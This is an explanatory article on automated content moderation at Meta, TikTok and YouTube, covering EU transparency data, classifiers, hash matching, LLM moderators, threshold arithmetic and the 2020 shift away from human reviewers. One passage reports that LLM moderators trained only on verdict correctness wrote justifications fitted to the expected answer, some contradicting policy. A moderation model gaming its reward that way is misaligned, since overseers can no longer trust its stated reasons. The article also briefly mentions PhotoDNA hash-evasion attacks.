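# Automated content removal and account suspension without human review

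## What are removals and bans without human review, and how common are they?

Content moderation is the enforcement of an online platform's rules about what people may post and how they may behave. On large platforms, software does most of the searching for violations. In many cases it also chooses the penalty and applies it before any employee has looked at the post or account. Penalties range from deleting one comment to permanent disablement, which means closing an account indefinitely.

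In a typical case, a man uploads a clip comparing kitchen knives. A classifier, a model that scores how likely an item is to break a given rule, rates the clip above the threshold for action under the platform's ban on weapon sales. The system removes the clip within seconds and adds a strike to his account. Enough strikes lead to restrictions or closure. He then gets a notice that names the rule and includes a button for contesting the decision. An employee may see the clip for the first time if the man contests the removal, but otherwise probably nobody at the company will see it.

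### Detection, decisions and mistakes

In that case, software found the clip, which is automated detection. It also chose and applied the penalty with no person reviewing the case first, which makes this a fully automated decision. If the software had put the clip in a queue for an employee to judge, the platform would have automated only the detection.

Company statistics often blur the difference between finding content before users report it and removing it without human review. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92 percent of them before anyone reported them, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The 92 percent figure doesn't show how many of those removals an employee decided.

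A wrongful removal, or false positive, is a penalty on something that did not break a rule. A missed violation, or false negative, is something that broke a rule and stayed up. The rule is nearly always the company's own. The European Commission found that platforms made 99 percent of their moderation decisions in the EU in the first half of 2025 to enforce their own terms and conditions.

Two measures describe how a system balances these mistakes. Precision is the share of removals that were correct, and recall is the share of all violations that the system caught. Take 1,000 posts, of which 20 break the rules (the numbers are invented):

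| | Broke the rules | Did not break the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 12 | 3 (wrongful removals) | 15 |
| Left up | 8 (missed violations) | 977 | 985 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Precision is 80 percent, since 12 of the 15 removed posts were violations. Recall is 60 percent, since 12 of the 20 violations were removed. A higher threshold would probably spare some of the three harmless posts that were removed, but it would let more violations through. Those three mistakes are 0.3 percent of the harmless posts and 20 percent of the removals, and a company can truthfully publish either figure.

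An appeal is a user's request that the platform review its decision, and a reversal is the platform's withdrawal of that decision. According to the Commission, users in the EU have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own channels since the current rules took effect, and the platforms have reversed 30 percent of them. Reversals are an imperfect count of wrongful removals because many people never appeal and a platform may restore a post for reasons other than error. Meta acknowledges in its *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the EU, that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored".

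### Why platforms automate

The most obvious reason is volume. People produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram every quarter, by Meta's count. TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last three months of 2025, only about 0.5 percent of uploads, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That implies roughly 35 billion uploads in a quarter, or nearly 400 million a day, which is more than any workforce could watch.

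But volume is mainly an argument for automated detection. Drecksler (2026) reported that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026 and had 3,738 human moderators for the region. If those moderators had decided every removal, each would have handled around 220 per working day. That workload is heavy but conceivable, though it excludes flagged posts that turn out to be harmless. However, the moderators could not have found those 104 million uploads among all the others without automation.

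Account closures alone, by contrast, would be too many for Meta's staff to review. Facebook closed 108.7 million accounts in the EU in the first half of 2025, around 600,000 a day, while Meta's entire safety and security team worldwide has about 40,000 people.

Speed is a better reason to automate the decision itself. Meta manually reviews every notice that users file under EU law to report illegal content on Facebook, except duplicates, which receive the same decision as the first notice. In the first half of 2025, the median time from such a notice to Meta's first action was 9.2 hours, and a post can reach most of its audience in that time. Some violations also get worse while they wait for review. Meta (2026) gave the example of a stolen account when it announced its newest moderation systems. Someone logged in from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. Each step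 looks innocent to a reviewer on its own, but software that analyzes them together can lock the thief out before a reviewer would have opened the case.

The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that replacing reviewers with AI would save Meta billions of dollars. The newspaper's sources believed the savings were the main purpose, since the company needs cash for its AI investments. Meta denies this, as heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) noted.

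The last reason is the effect of the work on reviewers, some of whom spend their days looking at violence and abuse. Meta requires the contractors who employ them to provide psychological support, which can include individual and group sessions and a round-the-clock support programme. Its March 2026 announcement lists "repetitive reviews of graphic content" among the jobs better suited to technology. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the writer Charles Arthur, who says the public disapproves when companies traumatise moderators but also complains about lost jobs and accountability when machines take over.

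Automated removal can spare human reviewers from seeing disturbing material, which is a serious argument for using it on that material. But spam made up 10.9 million of the 19.3 million posts that Facebook's software removed in the EU in the first half of 2025, and the reasons to spare people from reviewing spam are that the work is boring and companies would have to pay them to do it.

### How much of it software decides

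The best evidence comes from the European Union, where the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to report their moderation in two ways. For each decision, they must file a statement of reasons in a public database, briefly recording what they did and why. They must also publish periodic reports with totals, which should agree with the database.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares all 630.27 million statements that eight platforms filed for July to December 2025 with the same companies' reports for those months, which were the first to use a common EU template. Platforms record detection and decision separately in the database, and can mark a decision as fully automated, partially automated or not automated.

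Platforms reported very different levels of automation. TikTok marked about 91 percent of its statements as fully automated. X, formerly Twitter, marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, yet it recorded practically all of these supposedly manual decisions on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. Facebook and Instagram filed 237 million statements between them and marked none as fully automated.

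Meta's own reports, by contrast, show extensive automation. In the Facebook report for the first half of 2025, Meta wrote that the removal of content and accounts happens automatically "in most cases". Automation accounted for 19.34 million of 23.80 million removals of ordinary posts (81 percent) and 105.39 million of 108.74 million account closures (97 percent). Software also imposed all 893,650 restrictions that stopped creators from earning money on particular posts. Trujillo and colleagues found that the contradiction persisted in the second half of the year, when the reports showed extensive automation but the database contained no fully automated decisions.

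#### Why the two sources disagree

Part of the conflict is about coverage. The table compares Trujillo and colleagues' counts, in millions, of the decisions each platform made on its own initiative in the second half of 2025 to enforce its own terms.

| Platform | EU database | Platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
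| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| YouTube (ads) | 48.98 | 48.25 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| X | none | 20.87 |

X files statements only about illegal content that someone has reported to it, so the database omits the 20.87 million decisions X made under its own terms. Even if one accepts the claim that X moderates by hand, it rests on about 220,000 statements, almost all about synthetic media. The database also omits almost all of YouTube's decisions about ordinary users' videos and comments, though it includes nearly all of its decisions about ads.

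Differences in coverage can't explain the gap between Meta's two sets of figures, because their totals roughly match. The gap seems to come from which decisions are classed as "fully" automated. When Trujillo and colleagues combined partially and fully automated decisions, the gap became small for Facebook but stayed somewhat larger for Instagram. Meta apparently reports in both places that software took part, but doesn't report to the database that software acted alone.

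The line between partially and fully automated decisions can be confusing. Suppose an employee judges a picture once and software then deletes every later copy of it. Meta's matching technology works much like this, removing near-identical copies of things the company has already identified as violations. The thousandth deletion could be called partially automated, since a person judged the original. But nobody looked at the thousandth post or its caption, so by the definition above the decision was fully automated. A similar practice might also explain why Pinterest marked 99 percent of its statements as manual detection followed by a partially automated decision, while reporting very high levels of purely automated moderation elsewhere, though this is a guess. Trujillo and colleagues want the EU to publish tighter definitions of the three labels. They note that errors, different counting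 rules or separate internal teams could all produce such gaps, and that the data cannot show which source is more accurate.

#### What the figures still support

TikTok's 91 percent comes to about 154 million decisions, so even taking every other platform's labels at face value, software alone made about a quarter of all the decisions in the database. The true share must be much higher. If Facebook's decisions in the second half of 2025 were automated in roughly the proportions Meta gave for the first half, they would add about 160 million more and raise the share to around half. This estimate is rough, and it adds nothing for Instagram, Pinterest or YouTube.

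Even when the overall share of automated removals is high, the share varies widely by type of violation. On Facebook in the first half of 2025, Meta reported that automation handled 99 percent of removals for spam and 94 percent for nudity and sexual activity, but 49 percent for hateful conduct, 15 percent for bullying and harassment, and 11 percent for violence and incitement. At least until 2026, people still made most of the decisions that depended on the meaning of a sentence.

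TikTok relies more on automation, and its automated share is still rising. Social Media Today reported that TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, and that its automated systems handled 93.8 percent of violating content without human review. It put the automated share of removals at 94.1 percent for the first half of 2026. TikTok also gave the EU the 93.8 percent figure as its recall, so it is apparently counting only the violations it found. The automated share is lower worldwide, at about 87 percent of the videos removed in the last quarter of 2025. TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in October 2024 and reported 3,738 for the first half of 2026, which is about 41 percent fewer but 64 more than in the second half of 2025.

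YouTube's trend is harder to determine. In its own report, YouTube described far more automation than in its database entries, for both ads and user content, and listed 6,024 moderators whose work is not tied to a language. The database includes too few of YouTube's decisions on user content to show the trend.

### Meta replaces its reviewers

In January 2025, Meta promised less automation. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that using machines to scan for every kind of violation had led to "too many mistakes", and the company said it would focus its automated systems on severe violations such as terrorism and fraud. It kept one use for large language models, the AI behind chatbots, which was to take posts out of the review queues when Meta was sure they broke no rules, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. By the end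 of May, however, Meta wrote that language models had begun to outperform people in select policy areas, as WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported.

The larger change came on March 19, 2026, when Meta announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps and rely less on outside vendors for enforcement. Vendors such as Accenture have supplied human moderators for years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta said it would move an area to what it calls "AI-first enforcement" only once the new system had consistently outperformed the existing one in testing.

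According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), experts would continue to write the policies, train and check the models, and make "the final decision on appeals of account disablement". This wording commits Meta to human review when someone appeals the closure of an account. It doesn't commit Meta to human review before the closure or on appeals over a single deleted post.

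The Financial Times reported that by June 2026, language models had taken over about half of the review requests at Meta that would otherwise have gone to people. Its sources were four people familiar with the matter, according to *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. For some types of content, Meta aimed to cut human review by more than 90 percent before the end of the year. It had used Google's Gemini for the work and then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Staff objected that the models still deleted or quietly hid harmless posts and that the company lacked the oversight for so fast a rollout, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta rejected the criticism and pointed to tests in which its models made fewer errors than people.

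The figure of one half refers only to cases that Meta's older systems had passed to a person, often because they were difficult. Software was already making most of Meta's decisions. On Facebook in the EU, about 4.5 million of the 23.8 million post removals in the first half of 2025 fell outside the automated count. If language models had decided half of those, the automated share would have risen from 81 to about 91 percent. The real effect may differ, because the June figure also covers ads and posts that reviewers leave up. About half of the 4.5 million removals were for bullying, hateful conduct, or violence and incitement. Much of the rest concerned restricted goods, intellectual property and fraud.

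In its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), Meta credits language models with a fall in the amount of nudity and sexual activity that people saw on Facebook between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026.

On November 25 the Guardian published accounts of the transition from several Meta employees. One, quoted by Heer, described "skeleton teams", some of which had at times lost half or two-thirds of their staff. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that others said the systems handle nuance badly, particularly outside English, and that users now struggle to reach anyone who can fix a wrongful removal. These are the impressions of a few insiders, some of whom have watched colleagues lose their jobs, and they can't establish how often the systems make mistakes. They fit the June reports on the speed of the change. Meta replied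 that its new systems make fewer mistakes than people and that users can appeal. The reply, as Harrison Dupré quotes it, doesn't give the share of reviewing that the models now do, so the half reported in June is still the most recent public figure, and the deadline for the 90 percent target is only weeks away.

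## How does a system decide by itself to delete a post or close an account?

The language models now replacing Meta's reviewers work alongside two older kinds of software: classifiers, and fingerprint matching, which checks whether a file is a copy of known material. All three remove content only indirectly. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains that a model makes a prediction, for example that a post is hate speech, and separate enforcement software then deletes the post, shows it to fewer people or sends it to a reviewer.

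### Classifiers

Engineers train a classifier on posts that people have labelled as violations or as harmless. The model learns which features tend to go with each label, then gives every new post a score between 0 and 1. Because the score depends on how closely a post resembles the labelled ones, the classifier can catch a violation that nobody has seen before, but it also flags harmless posts that resemble violations.

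Satire often resembles banned speech, since a parody of a bigot uses the bigot's words. A news report about a death threat may have to repeat the threat. Medical images can cause the same problem. A parent might photograph a rash on a naked child to send to a doctor, and the image doesn't show why the parent took it.

Reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the insulted group now use among themselves, are hard for the same reason. *SLAyiNG* (2025), which presents a dataset of queer slang, tested two hate-speech classifiers on harmless examples. Reclaimed slurs and some other slang terms got the highest scores. At a threshold of 0.5, one classifier flagged 7.81 percent of the examples and the other flagged 31.16 percent. The same score can therefore mean different things in different models, so a platform has to set the threshold separately for each one.

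### Fingerprint matching

Fingerprint matching needs a bank of files that someone has already judged to be violations. Software reduces each file to a short code called a hash, then computes a hash for every upload and looks for a match. YouTube's Content ID uses a similar method for copyright.

An exact hash, such as MD5 or SHA-1, changes completely if anything in the file changes, so it finds only identical copies. A perceptual hash summarises what a picture looks like. Typically the software shrinks the image, records its coarse pattern of light and dark as a string of bits, and counts how many bits differ from a stored string. If few enough differ, it treats the two pictures as the same. Perceptual hashes are therefore fairly robust to changes in resolution or colour. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) reports that the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children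 uses both kinds, including Microsoft's perceptual hash PhotoDNA.

The difference allowed between matching images is itself a threshold, and Meta uses three images to show why it is hard to set. The first contains a false headline about public health. The second is a screenshot of the first, with a computer's menu bar across the top. The third looks almost the same as both, but two changed words make its headline true. Loose matching removes all three, while strict matching can miss the screenshot.

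This method won't flag the parent's medical photograph, because a new picture has no match in the bank. It can flag news reporting, though. A broadcaster that shows ten seconds of a banned propaganda video has uploaded a real copy of those ten seconds, and the hash contains no information about the journalist's commentary. A banned picture posted with a satirical caption has the same problem. Meta has an allowance for newsworthy posts, but its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) documents only 44 uses in the year to June 2025, so it can't be helping many ordinary users.

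Perceptual hashes are also vulnerable to deliberate attack. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* describes efficient ways to build an image whose PhotoDNA hash matches that of a different image, and to disguise a banned image so that it no longer matches. Still, a match is usually much better evidence than a classifier's score, if the stored file belongs in the bank.

### Language models that read the rules

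A language model can judge a post using the written text of a rule. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta's AI researchers set this up. The prompt contains the policy, the post and details of the account, including its name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. The model goes through the policy step by step, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. The probability it assigns to "violation" is the score, and the system acts if the score reaches a threshold.

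This has several advantages. The policy in the prompt can include an exception for satire or news reporting, and the recent posts may show that the account belongs to a comedian. If a parent writes "the doctor asked for this" beside a photograph, the model can take that into account, but if the photograph has no message, the model has little advantage over a classifier. Changing a rule can be as simple as editing the prompt, whereas Liu and colleagues estimate that collecting a few thousand expert labels usually takes several months. Meta says its newer systems cover languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, while earlier ones covered around 80 languages, and that they handle slang and niche subcultures better.

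But Neumann and Turk (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that having the policy in the prompt does not guarantee that the model will apply it as intended. Reclaimed slurs provide some evidence. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, gave eight AI systems 300 posts containing one of three slurs and compared the results with the majority view of people from the communities concerned. The systems scored between -0.10 and 0.30, where 0 is what guessing would achieve and 1 is perfect agreement. They did worst on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, where the best score was 0.04.

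Chance and Chang then added a sentence to the policy of ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for abusive ones. They conclude that the model had become more lenient without getting better at telling the two apart. That seems slightly harsh, since the scores of reclaimed uses fell about twice as far, but the exception clearly made the model more lenient toward abuse too.

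These results probably understate what current systems can do. The audit used older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 and gave them only the post, without the biography and recent posts that Meta's prompt includes. That context matters because judging these posts depends heavily on who is speaking. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) found in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* that even members of the same community agreed little about such posts, with scores of 0.06 to 0.21 on a similar scale. They had only 21 annotators, recruited through AI research groups, so the exact figures are not very reliable. Still, when community members can't agree about a post shown without context, there may be no right answer.

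Liu and colleagues found a problem that applies well beyond slurs, which is that the model's scores bunch up near 0 and 1. The model has often reached a conclusion in its written reasoning before it gives a verdict, so the final probability is extreme even if the reasoning was shaky. A threshold can't separate doubtful cases from clear ones if both score 0.99. In one task, when the researchers set the threshold so that 90 percent of flagged posts were real violations, the model found only 5 percent of all violations. Making it give a preliminary verdict, check specific facts and then decide again raised this to 59 percent. Averaging the scores from several separate runs also helped, but less.

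The researchers also found that when they rewarded a model only for correct verdicts, its reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Models also produced justifications to fit the expected answer, some of which contradicted the policy. Rewarding good reasoning as well reduced the problem. Even so, a fluent explanation for a deleted post may not give the actual reason the system deleted it.

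### Where to set the threshold

Suppose that a post has probability p of breaking a rule. Let c be the cost of a wrongful removal and m the cost of a missed violation, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If the system removes the post, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)c. If it leaves the post up, the expected cost is pm. Removal is the cheaper choice when

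(1 − p)c < pm,

which rearranges to

p > c/(c + m).

Only the ratio between the two harms matters. The invented numbers below show why the same evidence might justify deleting a post but not closing an account.

| | Deleting a post | Closing an account |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrongful penalty (c) | 1 | 20 |
| Cost of a missed violation (m) | 4 | 5 |
| Threshold, c/(c + m) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Expected cost of acting when p = 0.3 | 0.7 | 14 |
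| Expected cost of not acting when p = 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the system would delete a post with a 30 percent chance of being a violation, although the post is more than twice as likely to be harmless. The threshold follows from the assumption that a missed violation does four times as much damage as a wrongful removal, so anyone who finds it reckless would need to dispute that assumption.

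For accounts, the size of m depends heavily on the offence. If the harm of leaving a child abuser's account open is 80 instead of 5, the threshold for closure falls from 0.8 to 0.2. But a false accusation of child abuse is also far worse than an ordinary mistaken ban, and *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* points out that many people depend on the same few accounts for a large number of services. If c, the harm of a wrongful closure, also rises to 80, the threshold is 0.5. A platform that raises m but forgets to raise c will close many innocent people's accounts.

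A wrongful removal mostly harms the user, while a missed violation can bring the company bad publicity, lost advertisers and fines. A company that counted only its own losses would therefore probably set its thresholds for removal lower than its users would like.

The formula also assumes that the score is a true probability, and the slang experiment and the bunched scores both give reason to doubt this. In practice, engineers may ignore the costs and choose a threshold that meets a target on test data, such as 90 percent precision. Liu and colleagues allow for either approach. But precision is an average over all removals, so thousands of easy spam removals can keep it high even when most removals near the threshold are wrong.

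### Remove, review or leave up

Platforms with human reviewers can use two thresholds. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) describes one cutoff above which software filters a post automatically and another that lets clearly harmless posts skip inspection. Posts between the two go to a person. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a similar practice, in which software removes some posts when it is "near-certain" and sends less certain cases to reviewers. The general technique of having a model abstain on cases it is likely to get wrong is called "learning to reject". *AI, Meet Human* (2024) gives sarcastic posts as an example of what a moderation model might pass to a person.

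The same arithmetic gives the width of the middle band. If a review costs 0.3 on the table's scale and the reviewer is always right, review is worthwhile whenever both automatic options have an expected cost above 0.3. That covers scores from 0.075 to 0.7 for the post and from 0.06 to 0.985 for the account, so a person should review nearly every closure that is in any doubt.

Without human reviewers, the software must decide on posts in the middle band itself. It leaves up posts scoring between 0.075 and 0.2, including those that violate the rules, and removes posts scoring between 0.2 and 0.7, many of which are harmless. The platform therefore makes more mistakes of both kinds, even if the software is as accurate as before.

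Platforms more often run short of reviewers than lose them altogether, and a shortage raises the effective cost of each review, which narrows the band. *QUEST* (2021) used simulated moderation queues to test different settings because it found the thresholds for all markets and queues so closely tied to reviewer capacity. With the numbers above, reviewing posts stops being worthwhile once a review costs 0.8, while for accounts the limit is 4. A platform short of staff should therefore stop reviewing posts long before it stops reviewing account closures. Facebook seems to do the reverse in the EU, where it automates a larger share of closures than of post removals, but many of the closed accounts are presumably fake, and closing a fake account wrongs nobody.

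Meta's current approach is to put a language model in the middle band, which could work well. In Meta's latest tests, according to Harrison Dupré, the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 percent more violations, so the assumption of a perfect reviewer was too optimistic. But a language model only gives the post another score. If that score is nearly always close to 0 or 1, very few posts will seem doubtful enough to be sent to a person. The models may also have picked up some of the human reviewers' habits, because they were trained on those reviewers' past decisions, according to The Decoder.

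### From deleted posts to closed accounts

Most violations affect an account through strikes. Meta explained its system to the Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's moderation decisions, in *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, the Board's first case about permanent disablement. The two main reasons Meta closes an account are accumulated strikes and a single violation serious enough for immediate closure, which the Board calls "one and done".

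On Facebook, a first strike usually brings only a warning. According to Meta's *Restricting accounts* (2024), a user with two to six strikes temporarily loses particular features, such as posting in groups. The seventh strike stops the user from creating any content for one day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for a week, and the tenth and later ones for 30 days. Meta closes an account when it reaches a set number of ordinary strikes or a separate number of severe ones, but its public pages give no firm figure for either. Meta's *Disabling accounts* (2025) also contradicts *Restricting accounts* by mentioning 30-day restrictions after five strikes, not ten, which the Board criticised.

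Instagram counts strikes too, but it has no temporary suspensions. Meta told the Board that it restricts only live broadcasting there, which is open only to users with more than 1,000 followers. A user with fewer followers might therefore face no penalty between the first warnings and the loss of the account. The Board suggested making such accounts read-only for a set period.

Several rules limit how many strikes a user accumulates. All strikes expire after one year, and Meta's *Counting strikes* (2025) explains that most violations earn no strike if the post is more than 90 days old, or more than four years old for severe violations. Several posts removed at once may count as a single strike. If Meta reverses a removal, it also removes the strike. Users can also clear a first, non-severe strike by completing a short course on the rules. Meta reported in August 2025 that the courses had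 cleared more than two million strikes, and that nearly half of the respondents said they hadn't known the rule they broke.

These safeguards don't apply when Meta closes an account for a single violation, which it does for child sexual exploitation, serious threats, and some activity involving high-risk drugs or human exploitation. In the Board's case, an Instagram user with over 70,000 followers had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The account was close to the strike limit but hadn't reached it, even after ten bans on live broadcasting. Meta's staff closed it because of the threats, and only after the journalist had complained to employees she knew. The strike system, which can also penalize users wrongly, had failed to stop a dangerous one.

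Meta told the Board that it makes these single-violation judgments case by case. But many of the more than 750 public comments described accounts being permanently closed, apparently with no person involved, for child exploitation material that the users said they had never posted. The comments come from people with a grievance, and the Board treats them as anecdotal. Still, they fit the general warning in its decision that an automated error does far more harm when a single violation can close an account than when it only removes a post or adds a strike.

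An account can also be closed even if none of its posts break the rules. Meta may act on signals such as liking or saving violating material, or belonging to a group that it has removed for severe violations. Its *Account Integrity* policy also covers accounts with the same owner as a closed one and accounts with a "close linkage" to a network that breaks the rules. Meta says that it enforces the policy through a mix of automated and manual systems. Such evidence is indispensable against spammers and scammers, who run accounts in bulk, but it is indirect, so a researcher who joins an extremist group to study it produces much the same signals as a supporter.

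### Meta raises its thresholds

The change Meta announced in January 2025 is the closest thing to a public test of the trade-off. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the company's filters would need "much higher confidence" before taking anything down, and admitted that they would "catch less bad stuff". For less severe violations, Meta would generally wait for a user's report. It would also more often ask for agreement among several reviewers, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

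Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals it made in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding its action against large spam attacks. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March. By August the reported drop was more than 75 percent.

Part of the drop in mistakes came from removing less content. If a platform makes 1,000 removals and 15 percent are wrong, it makes 150 mistakes. If it makes 500 removals at the same error rate, it makes 75 mistakes and can report that it has halved them. Meta's removals fell by as much as 50 percent in total, according to EMARKETER, and Social Media Today called Meta's summary misleading for this reason.

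It isn't the whole explanation, however. The December 2024 estimate implies precision of 80 to 90 percent. Meta reported worldwide precision of more than 90 percent on Facebook and 87 percent on Instagram for the third quarter of 2025, and about 91 and 92 percent by mid-2026. The estimate and the later figures may not cover the same removals, but individual decisions seem to have become somewhat more accurate. The higher thresholds can't account for all of that improvement, because Meta had also switched off some of its most error-prone systems and given others more information to work with.

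Meta tracks violations that stay up by their prevalence, the estimated share of content views that go to violating material. In the first quarter of 2025, the prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent, or about one more view in every 10,000. Meta attributed the increase to a burst of bullying posts in March. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose more, and it kept rising.

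| Period | Violent and graphic content, share of views on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

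The share roughly tripled in 18 months, partly because the higher thresholds that reduced wrongful removals also left more violent content up. Nobody outside Meta can say how much of the rise they caused. Meta attributed the increase in the second quarter of 2025 directly to its changes to reduce mistakes, and the share fell at the end of the year when the company adjusted its detection again. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's increase mostly to measurement, and wars and attacks produce violent footage whatever the settings are.

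The bullying figure may leave out more of the harm, because Meta counts only bullying that is recognisable without a deeper understanding of context. A cruel private joke between classmates isn't counted, and software is also likely to miss it unless someone reports it. Meta seems to have had some doubts about relying on reports for younger users, since it kept proactively hiding bullying from teenagers. This amounts to giving m a higher value when the reader is a child.

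## What happened when platforms sent their reviewers home in 2020?

In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the largest platforms sent their content reviewers home and relied on software for much of the work. Many reviewers could not do their jobs from home, for which the companies gave privacy and legal reasons, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020). Facebook (2020) told a committee of the UK Parliament that around half of its 35,000 safety and security workers reviewed content directly, and that it had sent those reviewers home. It gave the most sensitive work to full-time employees, and by mid-May it had enabled most of the reviewers to work remotely.

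Sending reviewers home created a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes something that researchers would otherwise have to change themselves. The companies cut human review because of the pandemic, not because their software had become good enough. Many of the reviewers later returned, so researchers can compare the figures from before, during and after the cut.

### YouTube chooses to remove too much

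Normally, YouTube's software flagged videos and people decided what to do with many of them. Every quarter, reviewers cleared millions of flagged videos that broke no rules, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). The software could flag any video that might break the rules because reviewers would check it. Google acknowledged this when the reviewers left, writing in *Actions to reduce the need for people to come into our offices* that the systems were "configured deliberately to identify content that may violate our policies".

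YouTube saw two options. It could act only on what its remaining reviewers had time to check, which would keep accuracy high but leave more violations up, or it could let software remove videos without review and accept that some harmless ones would go too. It chose the second, accepting lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety. The child safety rules cover dares and challenges that people post innocently but that might endanger minors.

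To limit the damage, YouTube also promised in its March announcement not to issue strikes for videos removed without human review unless it was highly confident that they broke the rules. It warned that appeals would be slow, though it later assigned extra resources to them.

From April to June, YouTube removed 11.4 million videos, its highest quarterly total until then. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000 (TheWrap, *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*). Appeals nearly doubled, from 165,941 to 325,439 (MyJoyOnline), and reinstatements rose from 41,000 to 161,000 (Tubefilter, *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, 2020). The table also includes one quarter from before the pandemic (Android Central, *YouTube removed nearly 6 million videos for violations in a three-month period*) and one from two years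 later (Google, 2022).

| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Reinstated | Share of appeals that succeeded | Reinstated, as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2019 | 5.9 million | 108,779 | 23,471 | 22% | 0.4% |
| Jan–Mar 2020 | 5.6 or 6.1 million | 165,941 | about 41,000 | 25% | 0.7% |
| Apr–Jun 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,439 | about 161,000 | 49% | 1.4% |
| Jul–Sep 2022 | 5.6 million | about 271,000 | about 29,000 | 11% | 0.5% |

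The 2019 row is only roughly comparable, because in June 2020 YouTube changed how it counts appeals, and it also revised its reinstatement figures for the end of 2019.

YouTube's total removals for the first quarter of 2020 are uncertain. BusinessGhana's *2 million YouTube channels removed* and the marketing research company WARC both gave 6.1 million when YouTube's report on that quarter came out. In August, TheWrap gave 5.6 million, and YouTube wrote that removals had more than doubled, which fits only the lower number. A revision between the two reports would explain the difference, but YouTube's public log of corrections contains no change to that total. The choice barely matters here because reinstatements are about 0.7 percent of removals with either figure.

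That share doubled in the second quarter. Because people appealed fewer than 3 percent of removals, the share was still small, and the success of half the appeals doesn't mean that half of the removals were wrong. YouTube received about 160,000 more appeals than in the first quarter and reinstated about 120,000 more videos. If the other appeals succeeded at about the same rate as before, then about three in four of the additional ones succeeded.

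The rise in removals looks smaller over a longer period. WARC noted that the first-quarter total was about two million below normal. YouTube had removed 8,988,500 videos in April to June 2019, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter*, so removals in the same months of 2020 were 27 percent higher.

#### Speed, comments and channels

YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, defended automated removal for its speed. He told the Financial Times that more than half of the removed videos had no views and over 80 percent had fewer than ten, in an article that Low (2020) reposted as *Why YouTube Had To Replace AI With Humans For Pandemic Content Moderation*. Early removal is a real benefit, but it wasn't clearly a new one. BusinessGhana reported that 77 percent of the videos removed in the first quarter had ten views or fewer. In the second quarter,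 24 percent of removed videos had more than ten views, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*, which would leave 76 percent at ten or fewer. By those figures, YouTube removed far more videos in the second quarter but didn't catch a larger share of them early.

Comment removals tripled, from 694 million to 2.1 billion. Channel closures stayed at about two million, probably partly because the platform withheld strikes, three of which within 90 days close a channel. The flat total is weak evidence that few ordinary channels were closed by mistake. Spam, scams and misleading content accounted for 87.5 percent of closures in the first quarter, and several thousand mistaken closures would not be noticeable among two million.

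### Facebook and Instagram lose some kinds of enforcement

Tubefilter contrasted YouTube with Facebook, which had apparently preferred to remove too little. Facebook's own figures are more mixed. The table shows how many millions of items Facebook acted on, usually by removing them but sometimes by adding a warning.

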